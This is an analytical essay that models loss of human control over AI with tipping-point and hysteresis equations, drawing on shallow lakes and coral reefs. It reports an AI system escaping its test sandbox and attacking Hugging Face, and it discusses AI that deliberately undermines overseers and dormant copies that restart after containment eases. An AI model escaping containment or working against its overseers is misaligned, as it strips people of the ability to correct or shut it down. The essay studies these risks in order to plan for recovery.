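# Tipping points and hysteresis as models of irreversible loss of control over AI

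## How a system tips, and what losing control of AI means

A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state. Ecologists use the idea to explain why a murky lake can stay murky after people cut back the nutrients that clouded it, and climate scientists use it for ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. Such changes are often worrying because removing the cause does not reverse them. This raises the question of whether people who lost control of artificial intelligence could regain control by undoing whatever had caused the loss.

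The phrase "tipping point" reached a mass readership in the headline of TIME's 15 September cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). The story described growing alarm inside the AI industry after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. The cover showed a chatbot window with the question "How dangerous are you?" (La Nación, *La impactante tapa de la revista Time*, 2026). According to Mint's *Time Magazine's 'AI Tipping Point' cover sparks debate online*, Perrigo asked whether humans might come to struggle to control increasingly powerful systems, and readers complained of fear-mongering and one-sidedness. None of the complaints Mint collected concerned the threshold or whether anyone could cross back over it, which are questions that need a model.

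### A model with one equation

The simplest system that tips has one quantity that changes and one outside influence on it. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, review the general form, in which the speed of change depends on the system's present state and on one parameter. A standard instance is:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The parameter r is the forcing, or outside pressure on the system, such as the nutrients entering a lake. When the equation is applied to human control of AI, a high positive x represents a world in which people can direct, correct and shut down the AI systems that matter to them, and a negative x represents one in which they cannot. The parameter r then represents the balance of outside conditions, which growth in AI capability lowers and better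 oversight tools raise. Nobody has measured x or r for AI, so the numbers below only illustrate how the equation behaves and can't be used to estimate how close any real threshold is.

The other two terms describe what happens inside the system. The term +x is a self-reinforcing feedback that pushes x further up when x is positive and further down when x is negative. Similarly, people who supervise a machine every day might get better at it, while people who have stopped might lose the skill. The term −x³ is a brake, weak near zero and strong far from it, that keeps x from growing without limit in either direction.

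When r is zero, x is at rest (dx/dt = 0) at three values, 1, 0 and −1. If x is pushed from 1 down to 0.9, its rate of change is +0.17, so it climbs back. If it is pushed from 0 up to 0.1, the rate is +0.10, so it keeps rising until it reaches 1. The values 1 and −1 are therefore stable states, and 0 is the boundary between them. Every starting value above 0 leads to 1. These values form the upper state's basin of attraction, which is the set of conditions from which the system returns to that state. A system with two stable states under the same forcing is bistable. Hastings and colleagues use the common picture of a landscape, in which each stable state is the bottom of a valley and a ridge separates the valleys. They add that ecosystems, with their many interacting variables, usually have no exact landscape, though a generalised version can often stand in for it.

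Now let r fall slowly. The resting points move as follows.

| Forcing r | Upper stable state | Boundary | Lower stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.19 | none | none |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | −1.13 |
| −0.385 | 0.58, about to vanish | 0.58 | −1.15 |
| −0.5 | none | none | −1.19 |

By r = −0.3 the upper state has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.79, so an observer who tracked x alone would see a decline of about a fifth. But the boundary has risen from 0 to 0.34, so the safety margin, the push needed to knock the system out of its basin, has shrunk by more than half, from 1.00 to 0.45. Recovery from small pushes also slows, which can sometimes serve as a warning. At r = −0.385 the upper state meets the boundary at x = 0.58 and ceases to exist. The system then drops to −1.15, however small the last step in r. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation,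 and its exact location comes from setting the slope of the equation's right-hand side to zero. Solving 1 − 3x² = 0 gives x = ±0.577, and putting those values back into the equation gives r = ∓0.385.

If someone then notices and starts to undo the damage, raising r back to −0.3 changes almost nothing. Raising it to 0 returns the forcing to its original value and fully removes the cause, but x stays at −1, so the loss remains. The lower state vanishes only when r reaches +0.385, at x = −0.58, and the system then jumps up to x = 1.15. The rise in r needed for recovery, measured from the tipping point, is twice the fall from r = 0 that caused the loss. This property, called hysteresis, means that undoing a shift requires pushing the forcing back well beyond the level at which the shift happened.

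A system with hysteresis can still return to its earlier state, and the equation contains a second way for this to happen. With r at 0, a shove that carries x from −1 past the boundary at 0 returns the system to the upper state without any lasting change in the forcing. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, describe both ways for lakes, where managers can cut nutrient inputs far below the old threshold or intervene directly, for instance by digging out the sediment that has stored the nutrients. Engineers can also compute the inputs that steer a system around a hysteresis loop, as Griss Salas and King (2026) do in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, using neural networks trained on recorded behaviour. In all these cases, someone outside the system can still control it.

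How far r must move back to reverse the tip depends on the strength of the feedback. If we replace +x with +ax, where a is that strength, the two thresholds become r = ±2(a/3)^(3/2). With a = 1 this gives the 0.385 above, with a = 2 it gives 1.09, and with a = 0.5 only 0.14. At a = 0 the thresholds meet, and the system has one stable state for every value of r. Knowing that a system has feedbacks therefore tells us little about how it will behave unless we also know how strong they are.

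### Abrupt, self-reinforcing, irreversible

In everyday use, "tipping point" implies a change that is abrupt, self-reinforcing and irreversible, but these properties don't always occur together. In the fold, the change is abrupt and self-reinforcing, and reversing it is difficult but possible.

The case a = 0 shows that a change can be abrupt yet reversible. There x settles at the cube root of r, so moving r from +0.01 to −0.01 swings x from 0.22 to −0.22, and moving r back returns x along the same path. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of ice sheets as irreversible and self-amplifying, yet not abrupt on any human timescale. The loss is irreversible partly because the surface left behind is lower, where the air is warmer, so ice does not regrow even if the climate returns to what it was. A loss can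 also be irreversible without any feedback, as the extinction of a species is, whatever caused it.

Summer sea ice in the Arctic is a harder case because experts describe it differently. Kopp and colleagues regard its loss as neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, since the ice area declines in proportion to the forcing. Abrams and colleagues do see a feedback: 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker water adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C. But they count a change as self-propelling only if one unit of it, sent once around the loop, produces at least one more unit, and this test partly reconciles the two accounts. If 0.3 to 0.5 °C is the return from a single round, the initial 1 °C grows to a total of between 1.4 and 2 °C and then levels off, so the feedback amplifies the warming without making it self-propelling.

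How quickly people lose control of AI is a separate question from whether they can regain it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. If that is right, people who wait for a sudden break could miss a slow, permanent change. A dramatic incident, on the other hand, may be temporary and end within a week.

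Scientists have argued for two decades about how loosely the term "tipping point" is used. The term began with Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling, who studied American neighbourhoods that white residents left once the non-white share passed some level. Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller made it popular, and the climate scientist James Hansen used it in a 2005 lecture. Kopp and colleagues count more than 2,200 papers on climate tipping points, and researchers now apply the label to ocean circulation, electric cars, social cohesion and food waste. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines tipping as a system reorganising "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", and the "and/or" makes the definition broad enough to cover nearly all of these uses.

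Kopp and colleagues also object to the word "point" because it implies a unique threshold. They doubt that one exists even in the textbook case, the Atlantic overturning circulation (the system of currents that carries warm water north). One review put its threshold anywhere between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming, with low confidence. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run and persists in another under identical emissions, so no single level of forcing separates collapse from persistence. They worry, too, that talk of tipping makes social change look inevitable when people are still contesting it.

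Abrams and colleagues defend the term "tipping point" by narrowing it. They include Timothy Lenton, who helped bring the idea into climate science in 2007, so this is partly a defence by its founders. They require self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence, and rule out cases that lack any of these. Smartphone adoption does not count because it had no sharp threshold, even though network effects were strong and people became locked in. They largely accept the criticism that there is no single "point", since the threshold in a system with several influences is a surface. The Amazon forest, for example, might survive the loss of half its trees in some conditions and collapse after losing a fifth in others. They also prefer "persistence" to "irreversibility", and grade it from changes that nobody can undo on any useful timescale, through changes that are possible but very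 expensive to undo, to changes that deliberate action can reverse fairly quickly.

Their reply deals less well with the model runs that diverge under identical emissions. The fold equation can help there, because for any r between the two thresholds a random shock may or may not push x over the boundary, so two systems with the same history of forcing can end in different states. (Shocks are one of three routes to tipping; the others are slow forcing and forcing that changes too fast.) This preserves the idea of alternative states but gives up a single number for the threshold. In the synthesis, Abrams and colleagues also compare different kinds of system and rate threshold behaviour weakest in social ones, because people can foresee a threshold and move it. Human control over AI is at least partly a social system, so the claim that it has a sharp threshold needs evidence.

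### What counts as losing control

Definitions of "loss of control" also differ on whether control can be regained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert assessment published in February, describes AI systems "coming to operate outside of anyone's control", with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a much less demanding definition. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the code refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention whether they could regain it.

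Defining loss of control as irreversible is useful for planning responses to catastrophe, but not for asking whether a loss would be reversible, because the definition excludes cases people easily recovered from and leaves only the bad ones. It is safer to use the term more broadly, for any situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems whose actions matter to them. Such a loss may be local and temporary, or general and permanent.

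A local loss of control occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI system left the isolated environment in which the company was testing it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Reuters, as relayed by La Nación, reported that the attack continued for several days before OpenAI understood that its own system was responsible. Until then, OpenAI could hardly have stopped it. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) calls the recent incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control. Their value as evidence about a general, permanent loss of control depends on whether it differs from them in degree or in kind. Incidents that people survive and investigate cannot settle that question alone.

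*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It places twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, which covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which covers how hard the event is to interrupt. It then divides the plane into "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, difficult but possible to contain) and "strict" loss of control (maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction). The distinction between severity and persistence is valuable, but the placement of the scenarios gives it limited support because the team used economic impact as a stand-in for both. This makes it hard to tell a minor but permanent loss from a severe one that ends in a month, and a theory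 of hysteresis needs to separate those cases.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates the two cases in the Safety Report's definition, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Governments need containment and recovery plans for the costly cases, but only preparation beforehand helps with the impossible ones. In the model, the costly cases have hysteresis, with a return threshold that is far off but reachable, and the impossible ones are absorbing states, which a system never leaves. Gruetzemacher thinks that people can turn some impossible cases into costly ones by hardening infrastructure in advance, for example by giving energy systems physical shutdown mechanisms that only humans control.

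Control can also be lost actively, when AI systems undermine oversight, or passively, when people hand over so many decisions that their control wears away. The Safety Report concentrates on active loss and mostly sets passive loss aside, while the Singapore Consensus includes both. Experts disagree about how likely either is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February, before the July break-in, the Safety Report judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

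### What the model needs in order to apply

The fold equation can guide thinking about AI only if four conditions hold, and a case may meet some but not others.

A tipping-point model needs an identifiable state and an identifiable forcing, but with AI each combines several variables. The Safety Report lists three conditions that would have to coincide for a severe loss of control: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. These can change separately, so any threshold would be a surface, like the Amazon's, and the Safety Report warns that capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to tell when someone has crossed one. Griss Salas and King point out that stable systems are hard to identify from data, because a system that keeps returning to equilibrium reveals little about its other behaviour,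 and quite different equations can fit the same record. By the same reasoning, years of AI systems behaving well under supervision would do little to show where the fold is, or whether there is one.

The feedbacks must also be strong enough to produce two stable states. Gruetzemacher describes a candidate loop in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, which makes them more dependent and leaves them with less practice. But as Arctic ice shows, a feedback loop alone is not enough. If each loss of skill causes only a smaller further loss, human control shrinks as AI capability grows and recovers along much the same path as people restore oversight. Stronger feedback traps people in a state of low control. Gruetzemacher may underrate this risk, since he counts lost skills among the accidental losses of control, which he expects to end once someone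 breaks the coupling between systems. Switching off the AI would not quickly restore the skills.

A third requirement is that disturbances, like storms over a lake, are not aimed at an outcome. When r = 0, it takes a shove of 1.00 to cross the boundary. If shoves of 0.3 come from random directions, with time to recover in between, the system will usually stay where it is, but four in quick succession in the same direction will carry it over. An AI system that worked against its overseers could choose the direction and timing of its shoves and adjust them as the overseers responded. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control for this reason, and mentions dormant copies that might restart once people relax their containment measures. The equation cannot represent this kind of opposition, because its r and its shocks are set from outside and do not depend on anyone's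 goals.

Finally, recovery requires somebody who can reverse the forcing. When Abrams and colleagues call a tipped state persistent, they mean that the system will not return by itself; people outside it may still bring it back, as engineers do when they restart a failed power grid. After a local loss of control, such people remain. If one company cannot stop its agents, another company, a network operator or a government may be able to. A general loss is different, because x in this reading is people's ability to direct and correct AI, and raising r takes that same ability. The further x falls, the fewer people can raise r, and if nobody can raise it to +0.385, the system stays tipped even though the model has a return threshold. Gruetzemacher's proposals give some idea of what raising r might involve. He would cut off what an AI system needs to operate (data centres, networks, electricity,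 factories and robots), and at the most severe level he accepts catastrophic damage to society from the shutdown itself in order to stop something worse.

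## Shallow lakes: two stable states and the way back

Ecologists cite shallow lakes more often than any other ecosystem as a real case of the fold. A lake a metre or two deep can be clear, with plants covering the bottom, or turbid, with algae and mud clouding the water. The forcing that turns a clear lake turbid is eutrophication, in which sewage and farmland add nutrients, mainly phosphorus and nitrogen, to the water. Lake managers have spent decades trying to reverse this shift.

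### How a clear lake turns turbid and stays so

*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) gave the account that much later work builds on. When nutrients first rise, a lake full of plants hardly changes. The plants take nutrients out of the water, hold the sediment in place and shelter *Daphnia*, water fleas that graze on algae, from fish. Algae still increase somewhat, so less light reaches the bottom. At a critical turbidity, the plants die from lack of light.

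When the plants die, all of these protections disappear together. Wind stirs up the bare sediment, and so do bream, which dig in the mud for food. Fish eat the exposed *Daphnia*, and the algae multiply. The water is now too dark for new plants to take hold, even if nutrients fall back to their level just before the collapse. Threadlike blue-green algae make this worse. According to Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur in *On the Dominance of Filamentous Blue-Green Algae in Shallow Lakes*, these algae outcompete others in dim light and also cloud the water more per unit of phosphorus, so they produce the shade that favours them. The sediment also stores phosphorus during the years of pollution and can release it for years afterwards.

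Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues condense this into an equation. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the earlier model, it is:

dx/dt = L − bx + c·f(x)

Here x is the amount of nutrients held in floating algae, which make the water turbid. L is the nutrient loading from outside, b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, and c is the strength of recycling inside the lake. The function f(x) stays near 0 while x is low and rises steeply toward 1 as x passes a threshold. As an example, let b = 1 and f(x) = x⁸/(x⁸ + 1), which puts the threshold at x = 1.

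With c = 1, the lake turns turbid when L rises past 0.66 and clears again only when L falls below 0.39. Doubling the recycling to c = 2 lowers the first threshold only slightly, to 0.59, but lowers the second below zero, so the lake stays turbid even if people stop all pollution. An accumulated store can therefore prevent a system from recovering while barely changing when it tips. The equation overstates the permanence because it treats c as constant, while a real store of phosphorus slowly runs down or gets buried.

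### Lake Veluwe, 1957 to 1996

The standard numerical example is Lake Veluwe, which Dutch engineers created in 1957 by reclaiming land around it. It covers about 30 square kilometres and averages 1.5 metres in depth. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than 30 years of monitoring data from the lake in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007). The most important plants in their account are stoneworts, algae that form meadows on the lake bed.

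| Years | Total phosphorus (mg per litre) | Visibility | Stoneworts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1970 | above 0.20 by 1969 | to the bottom at first | extensive, then shrinking |
| 1971–1985 | above 0.10 | under 0.4 m | none |
| 1986–1995 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.4–1.0 m | back in the shallows around 1990 |
| From 1996 | 0.04–0.06 | over 1 m | more than 30% cover |

The stoneworts vanished when phosphorus was above 0.20 mg per litre and began to return only when it was below 0.10. They still covered about a tenth of the lake in 1967, when phosphorus was at an estimated 0.17, but there were none in 1985, when it was at roughly 0.10. These field data show hysteresis, since the lake was in a worse state with less phosphorus.

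In the years between the two thresholds, the lake stayed turbid mainly because of suspended sediment. In 1979 the managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and began flushing the lake each winter with cleaner water from a neighbouring polder. Phosphorus and algae promptly fell to about a quarter of their peak levels, but the water became no clearer. Wind and bream kept stirring up a loose layer of accumulated sediment, so material other than algae now contributed more than four times as much to the turbidity as algae did. Stored phosphorus, often blamed for slow recovery, played only a small part, partly because the flushing carried it away.

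The lake then returned to clear water in stages. A run of severe winters in the mid-1980s helped to break the dominance of the blue-green algae. Stoneworts recolonised the shallows, and for several years the water above them was clear while the deeper parts stayed turbid. Between 1993 and 1998 commercial fishing removed about 30 kg of bream per hectare each year, reducing the stock from 120 to 40 kg per hectare. The plants spread into deeper water, zebra mussels returned and filtered the water, and in 1996 the whole lake was clear, 17 years after the cut in phosphorus. Dredging and record rainfall clouded the lake in 2002, but it cleared again the following year.

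Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone cannot prove causation. They also had to reconstruct the plant cover of the 1960s from counts of plant-eating birds, and the phosphorus level of 1967 from another chemical measurement. Nitrogen is a more serious complication. It stayed high in most years of the recovery and fell below about 1.2 mg per litre only in 1996 and 1997, when the stoneworts spread fastest. If nitrogen was holding the stoneworts back, the recovery was slow partly because managers had not yet fully removed the cause, and that part of the delay was not hysteresis.

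A delay can also look like hysteresis. Stoneworts need years to build up a bank of seeds and spores in the sediment, so their recovery would lag behind any improvement in the water even in a lake with only one stable state. Researchers can tell the two apart by holding nutrients steady and waiting to see whether the lake recovers, as a lagging lake would, rather than a bistable one. Nobody did this at Lake Veluwe, where phosphorus kept falling and the fishing fleet also changed conditions in the lake.

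### Slow relief and sudden shocks

Cutting nutrients works in many lakes, but slowly and often incompletely. In a synthesis of 35 long-term cases, the Danish ecologist Erik Jeppesen and his co-authors found that most lakes had less phosphorus, fewer algae and clearer water after the external load fell, though phosphorus from within the lake delayed the recovery. Ibelings and colleagues report that phosphorus and algae also declined in most managed Dutch lakes, but that in many the water did not clear. Freshwater Blog's *Macrophyte recovery in eutrophic shallow lakes requires both internal and external restoration* (2018) describes a study of 21 lakes by Sabine Hilt and her team, who found that many were in an intermediate condition after nutrient reduction, with clear water in spring and algal blooms in summer.

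The faster method is biomanipulation, a deliberate change to the food web, usually by removing most of the bream and roach. Bream stir up sediment and roach eat *Daphnia*, so removing them weakens two of the feedbacks that keep the lake turbid. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues call this "shock therapy", and it corresponds to the shove across the basin boundary in the earlier model. With c = 1 and L = 0.5, the lake is stable at x = 0.50 (clear) and x = 1.45 (turbid), and a shock only has to bring x below 1.00 for the lake to return to the clear state.

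The size of the shock mattered in practice. *Lake Restoration by Fish Removal* (Søndergaard, Liboriussen and colleagues, 2008) compared 36 Danish lakes before and after fish removal, correcting for the general fall in nutrients over the same years. In the 9 lakes that lost less than about 200 kg of fish per hectare within three years, almost nothing changed. Of the 27 that lost more, over three quarters responded. Visibility almost doubled over the first 8 to 10 years, while algae and suspended matter fell to between 50 and 70% of their earlier levels. This fits the idea that a push must cross a boundary, but the team chose the 200 kg dividing line in advance and somewhat arbitrarily, so it doesn't show where any such boundary lies. Stocking lakes with young pike, a gentler way of reducing the same fish, almost never improved the water in the 47 lakes covered by a report cited in Liboriussen,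 Søndergaard and Jeppesen's (2007) survey of Danish restoration.

The effects in the 36 lakes were mostly significant for 6 to 10 years, after which many lakes drifted back towards their old condition, although few had records longer than a decade. *Lake restoration*, a wider review of more than 70 projects, mainly in Denmark and the Netherlands, reports a similar pattern. In more than half of the fish removals, the water cleared and algae fell by more than half within the first few years, but most of the lakes with longer records were turbid again within ten years. The review attributes the relapses to continued pollution, phosphorus released from the sediment and the failure of plants to establish themselves firmly enough to keep the water clear.

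These relapses don't necessarily count against the theory of two stable states, because the theory predicts that a shock will fail where nutrients are too high for a clear state to exist. In the equation with c = 1, that happens when L is above 0.66. At L = 0.7, a lake that a shock has carried down to x = 0.5 starts back towards turbidity at once, but it slows to a fifth of its initial speed near x = 0.77, where the clear state used to be. Such a lake could stay fairly clear for years and look like a success. Many Danish lakes may have been in this position. Liboriussen, Søndergaard and Jeppesen point out that half of the 40 lakes where people had removed fish started with more than 0.16 mg of phosphorus per litre, and that many of the treated lakes were too rich in nutrients for a lasting effect. Managers ran hardly any trials in nutrient-poor lakes, where a single shock has the best chance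 of working permanently.

### The case against two stable states

The strongest challenge came from Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), whose group included Jeppesen and Søndergaard, two of the scientists who had documented the fish removals. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, they used 2,986 summer averages from 902 shallow lakes, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the United States, to test whether nutrient levels alone could predict chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates how much algae the water holds.

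Their test averages each lake's chlorophyll over several years, which removes much of the yearly variation caused by weather and fish populations. If lakes have two stable states, the averaged points should separate into a clear group and a turbid group, and a single line should predict them no better than it did before averaging. If there is only one state for each nutrient level, the points should move closer to the line. The team confirmed on simulated lakes that the method could distinguish these cases, including when some lakes switched state partway through the record.

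The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes with one state. In the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained 70% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 83% in the averages. Neither the chlorophyll values nor the prediction errors split into two groups. Davidson and colleagues also count the relapses after fish removal as evidence for their view, since a stable clear state should have survived. They accept that plants and algae each improve their own conditions, but conclude that these feedbacks are too weak or too short-lived to keep a lake clear or turbid regardless of its nutrient levels. In a conference abstract, Davidson and Sayer added sediment records from three lakes, where plants disappeared after decades of gradual change. Co-author Daniel Graeber says in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that adding predatory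 fish cannot keep lakes clear in the long term and only a consistent reduction of nutrients can.

This is good evidence that most lakes do not stay for years in one of two sharply different algal states. It is weaker evidence about hysteresis in plants and water clarity, which the study did not test. At Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll fell promptly when phosphorus fell, but the plants and clear water took another decade or more to return, so a study of chlorophyll alone could have missed much of what kept that lake turbid.

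Two stable states should appear only at intermediate nutrient levels, and when Davidson and colleagues restricted the data to such a range, only 27 lakes had five-year averages. The results were still mostly consistent with those from the full data, but a minority of bistable lakes would be easy to miss in so small a sample. The tests might also miss a smaller gap between the states than the one in the main simulation, where chlorophyll was 40 micrograms per litre in one state and 170 in the other at the same moderate nitrogen level.

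Later publications have not settled the dispute. Several of the sceptics continued their argument in *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* (Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues, 2024). But *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds*, a study of artificial ponds, reports a second state that a few key species help to maintain, and the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* still treats shallow lakes as the model case of tipping under slow forcing. The theory's continued popularity does not answer the 2023 data. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues had warned in 2001 that neither an abrupt shift nor a known feedback proves that two stable states exist, and wrote that the best cases combine repeated shifts, studies of the feedbacks and models that fit the field data.

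On present evidence, some lakes, perhaps including Lake Veluwe, may well have two stable states, but ecologists can't assume that shallow lakes in general do. Both camps agree that years of pollution have lasting effects that delay recovery, and that the effects of a shock don't last if nutrients stay high. They disagree about whether a lake at moderate nutrient levels would eventually clear without help.

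### Legacies, shocks and the manager of an AI system

The lakes suggest two ideas to test on AI. The better supported one concerns legacies, or what remains after an inflow is cut. In 1979 the Dutch managers reduced the nutrients flowing into Lake Veluwe, but this did not immediately remove those that had already built up there. Similarly, if a government halted new uses of AI, the systems already embedded in hospitals, banks and power grids would keep running, and the departments, procedures and trained staff they had replaced would still be missing.

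How serious this is depends on whether the stock wears away. If contracts expire and organisations rehire, people regain control late, as in a lake whose recovery is only delayed. If other systems and habits have grown up around the installed systems and keep them necessary, the return threshold might be far off or out of reach, as it is in the equation when recycling doubles. Researchers could look for this difference by checking whether human oversight in organisations that have cut back their use of AI recovers at the level of use at which it had declined, or only at a much lower one. They would need to measure oversight directly, because a falling count of AI deployments could mislead them, just as someone looking only at phosphorus figures in the early 1980s would have thought Lake Veluwe was recovering well.

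The second idea is that a large, brief shock can succeed where slow relief fails. For AI, the shock might be a coordinated shutdown of many systems at once, long enough for people to take back the work and rebuild the means to supervise it. Reducing use by a few per cent a year might never achieve this if each office that cut back still depended on others that had not. But the Danish record gives little reason to expect that a shutdown alone would be enough. Lakes relapsed where plants did not establish themselves, and a shutdown would probably fail too if nobody took over what the machines had been doing. It would also fail if competition between firms or states remained so strong that no arrangement with people in charge was stable, which would be like removing fish from a lake that is still heavily polluted.

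Both remedies need an outside manager. The lakes were managed by water authorities, county governments and fishing crews, none of which were weakened by the turbid water. With AI, clearing away a legacy would be up to the organisations that own the installed systems, and the regulators and public purchasers who can compel or pay them to replace those systems. Only those who control data centres, networks and electricity could deliver the shock, probably on a government's orders. All these bodies increasingly use AI in their own work, so they are less separate from the problem than a water authority is from a lake. Søndergaard, Liboriussen and colleagues also expect the most nutrient-rich lakes to need repeated fish removal, which suggests that whoever shut down the AI systems might need to be able to do it again ten years later.

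## Reefs and grasslands: does removing the cause bring a system back?

Lake managers could cut the inflow of nutrients, remove the fish, and repeat the treatment if the lake relapsed. On coral reefs and grasslands, people have more often ended a disturbance, or seen it end on its own, and then waited. Some of these systems returned to their earlier state within a decade or two, but others that looked similar did not.

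### Jamaica: a reef that came back and lost its coral again

In the late 1970s, living coral covered more than half of the seabed on Jamaica's reefs. By the early 1990s, coral covered less than 5% and seaweed covered more than 90% (Hughes 1994, *Catastrophes, phase-shifts, and large-scale degradation of a Caribbean coral-reef*). Fishing had removed most of the fish that eat seaweed, which left the grazing to a sea urchin, *Diadema antillarum*. A hurricane in 1980 broke up much of the coral, and a few years later a disease killed most of the urchins. Seaweed then took over the bare rock on which young corals would have settled.

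In *Coral-reef catastrophe*, an exchange between Hodgson, Ogden and Hughes, the critics objected that this list of causes was incomplete because the monitoring had left out at least one potentially important cause. People trying to restore a reef can't tell whether they have removed every cause unless they know them all.

One reef, Dairy Bull near Discovery Bay on the north coast, recovered anyway. Idjadi, Lee and colleagues (2006) reported in *Rapid phase-shift reversal on a Jamaican coral reef* that its coral cover doubled in nine years to about 54%, while seaweed fell from 45% to 6%. The blog post *Jamaican phoenix?* (2006) quotes their co-author Bill Precht as saying that the reef was still heavily overfished and had no new protection from wastewater. The team speculated that old, long-lived coral colonies had helped it recover. Urchins had also begun to return to parts of the Jamaican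 coast, and Idjadi, Haring and Precht (2010) later found in *Recovery of the sea urchin Diadema antillarum promotes scleractinian coral growth* that the urchins help young corals settle and grow.

The recovery didn't last. In 2005 the sea grew so warm that corals bleached, expelling the microscopic algae that feed them, and many died. Quinn and Kojis (2008) described the result in *The recent collapse of a rapid phase-shift reversal*. A survey covering 2002 to 2012, *Evidence of initial coral community recovery*, found that the reef was starting to recover again.

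Idjadi, Haring and Precht argue from such evidence that Jamaica's reefs went through rapid shifts and are not held in a second stable state. This is plausible for Dairy Bull, where coral returned once grazing increased, but harder to extend to the rest of the coast. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Status and Trends of Caribbean Coral Reefs* (2014) includes photographs of one spot at Discovery Bay where corals dominated in 1975 and seaweed dominated in 2013.

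### The Seychelles: one heatwave, two outcomes

A marine heatwave in 1998 killed about 90% of the living coral around the inner Seychelles islands, reducing its cover to roughly 3%. The heat then ended at every reef, which removed the immediate cause. Graham, Wilson and colleagues followed 17 of these reefs from 1994 to 2022 (*Increased resilience and a regime shift reversal through repeat mass coral bleaching*, 2024). Eleven regained their earlier coral cover, about a quarter of the seabed, by 2011 or 2014. The other six shifted to seaweed, which came to cover around 40% of them.

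According to *Drivers and predictions of coral reef carbonate budget trajectories*, depth and physical structure best predicted which reefs recovered, and deep reefs with a complex surface did better than shallow, flat ones. The biomass of plant-eating fish was also a main predictor. Legal protection made little difference. Of the 21 reefs in *Changing role of coral reef marine reserves in a warming climate*, 12 recovered and nine shifted, and marine reserves did no better than fished reefs.

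Such predictors are not reliable everywhere. Researchers at Aldabra, a remote atoll in the same country, scored its reefs for resilience in 2015, a year before the next major heatwave. *Supporting resilience-based coral reef management using broadscale threshold approaches* reports that six years after that heatwave, coral cover was between 43 and 107% of its earlier level, depending on the site. The scores did not always match the outcome. One site that had scored very low, mainly because its structure was simple, recovered well.

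The split in the Seychelles looks like a system with two basins of attraction, in which the same heatwave pushed some reefs over the boundary but not others. But the reefs were not identical, and the heatwave may have permanently changed some of them. Dead coral crumbles into rubble, and *Coral rubble facilitates feeding opportunities for invertivorous reef fishes* describes some reefs in the area as dominated by it. If young corals can't survive on loose rubble, such a reef might now have only one stable state, and removing the seaweed would not bring the coral back.

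A second heatwave, in 2016, was at least as severe as the first. None of the 11 recovered reefs shifted to the seaweed state, although Graham and colleagues had expected the heatwave to push more reefs into it. Coral on the recovered reefs also grew back faster, reaching 15% cover in six years, compared with ten the first time. On one of the six shifted reefs, the seaweed disappeared and coral rose to 17%. The heat may have killed the seaweed there, much as removing fish can clear a lake. The case is ambiguous because coral on that reef was already increasing in 2014 and the other five reefs stayed in the seaweed state.

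Graham and colleagues suggest several reasons for the faster recovery. Some corals had probably become more tolerant of heat, and plant-eating fish had multiplied since 1998 and kept more rock clear for young corals. More adult corals had also survived to breed, with coral cover on the recovering reefs at 8% in 2017, compared with the 3% estimated for the area soon after the first heatwave. Surviving adults mattered especially because the islands are far from other reefs that might supply larvae.

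The outlook for coral worldwide is worse. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, from a large international group led by Timothy Lenton, puts the tipping point for warm-water reefs at about 1.2 °C of global warming (range 1.0 to 1.5 °C). The world has already warmed by about 1.4 °C. The report concludes that reefs are now crossing the threshold and will survive on a meaningful scale only if temperatures fall again. Hastings and colleagues point out that an ecosystem past its tipping point can decline slowly enough for quick action to rescue it, and give coral as an example.

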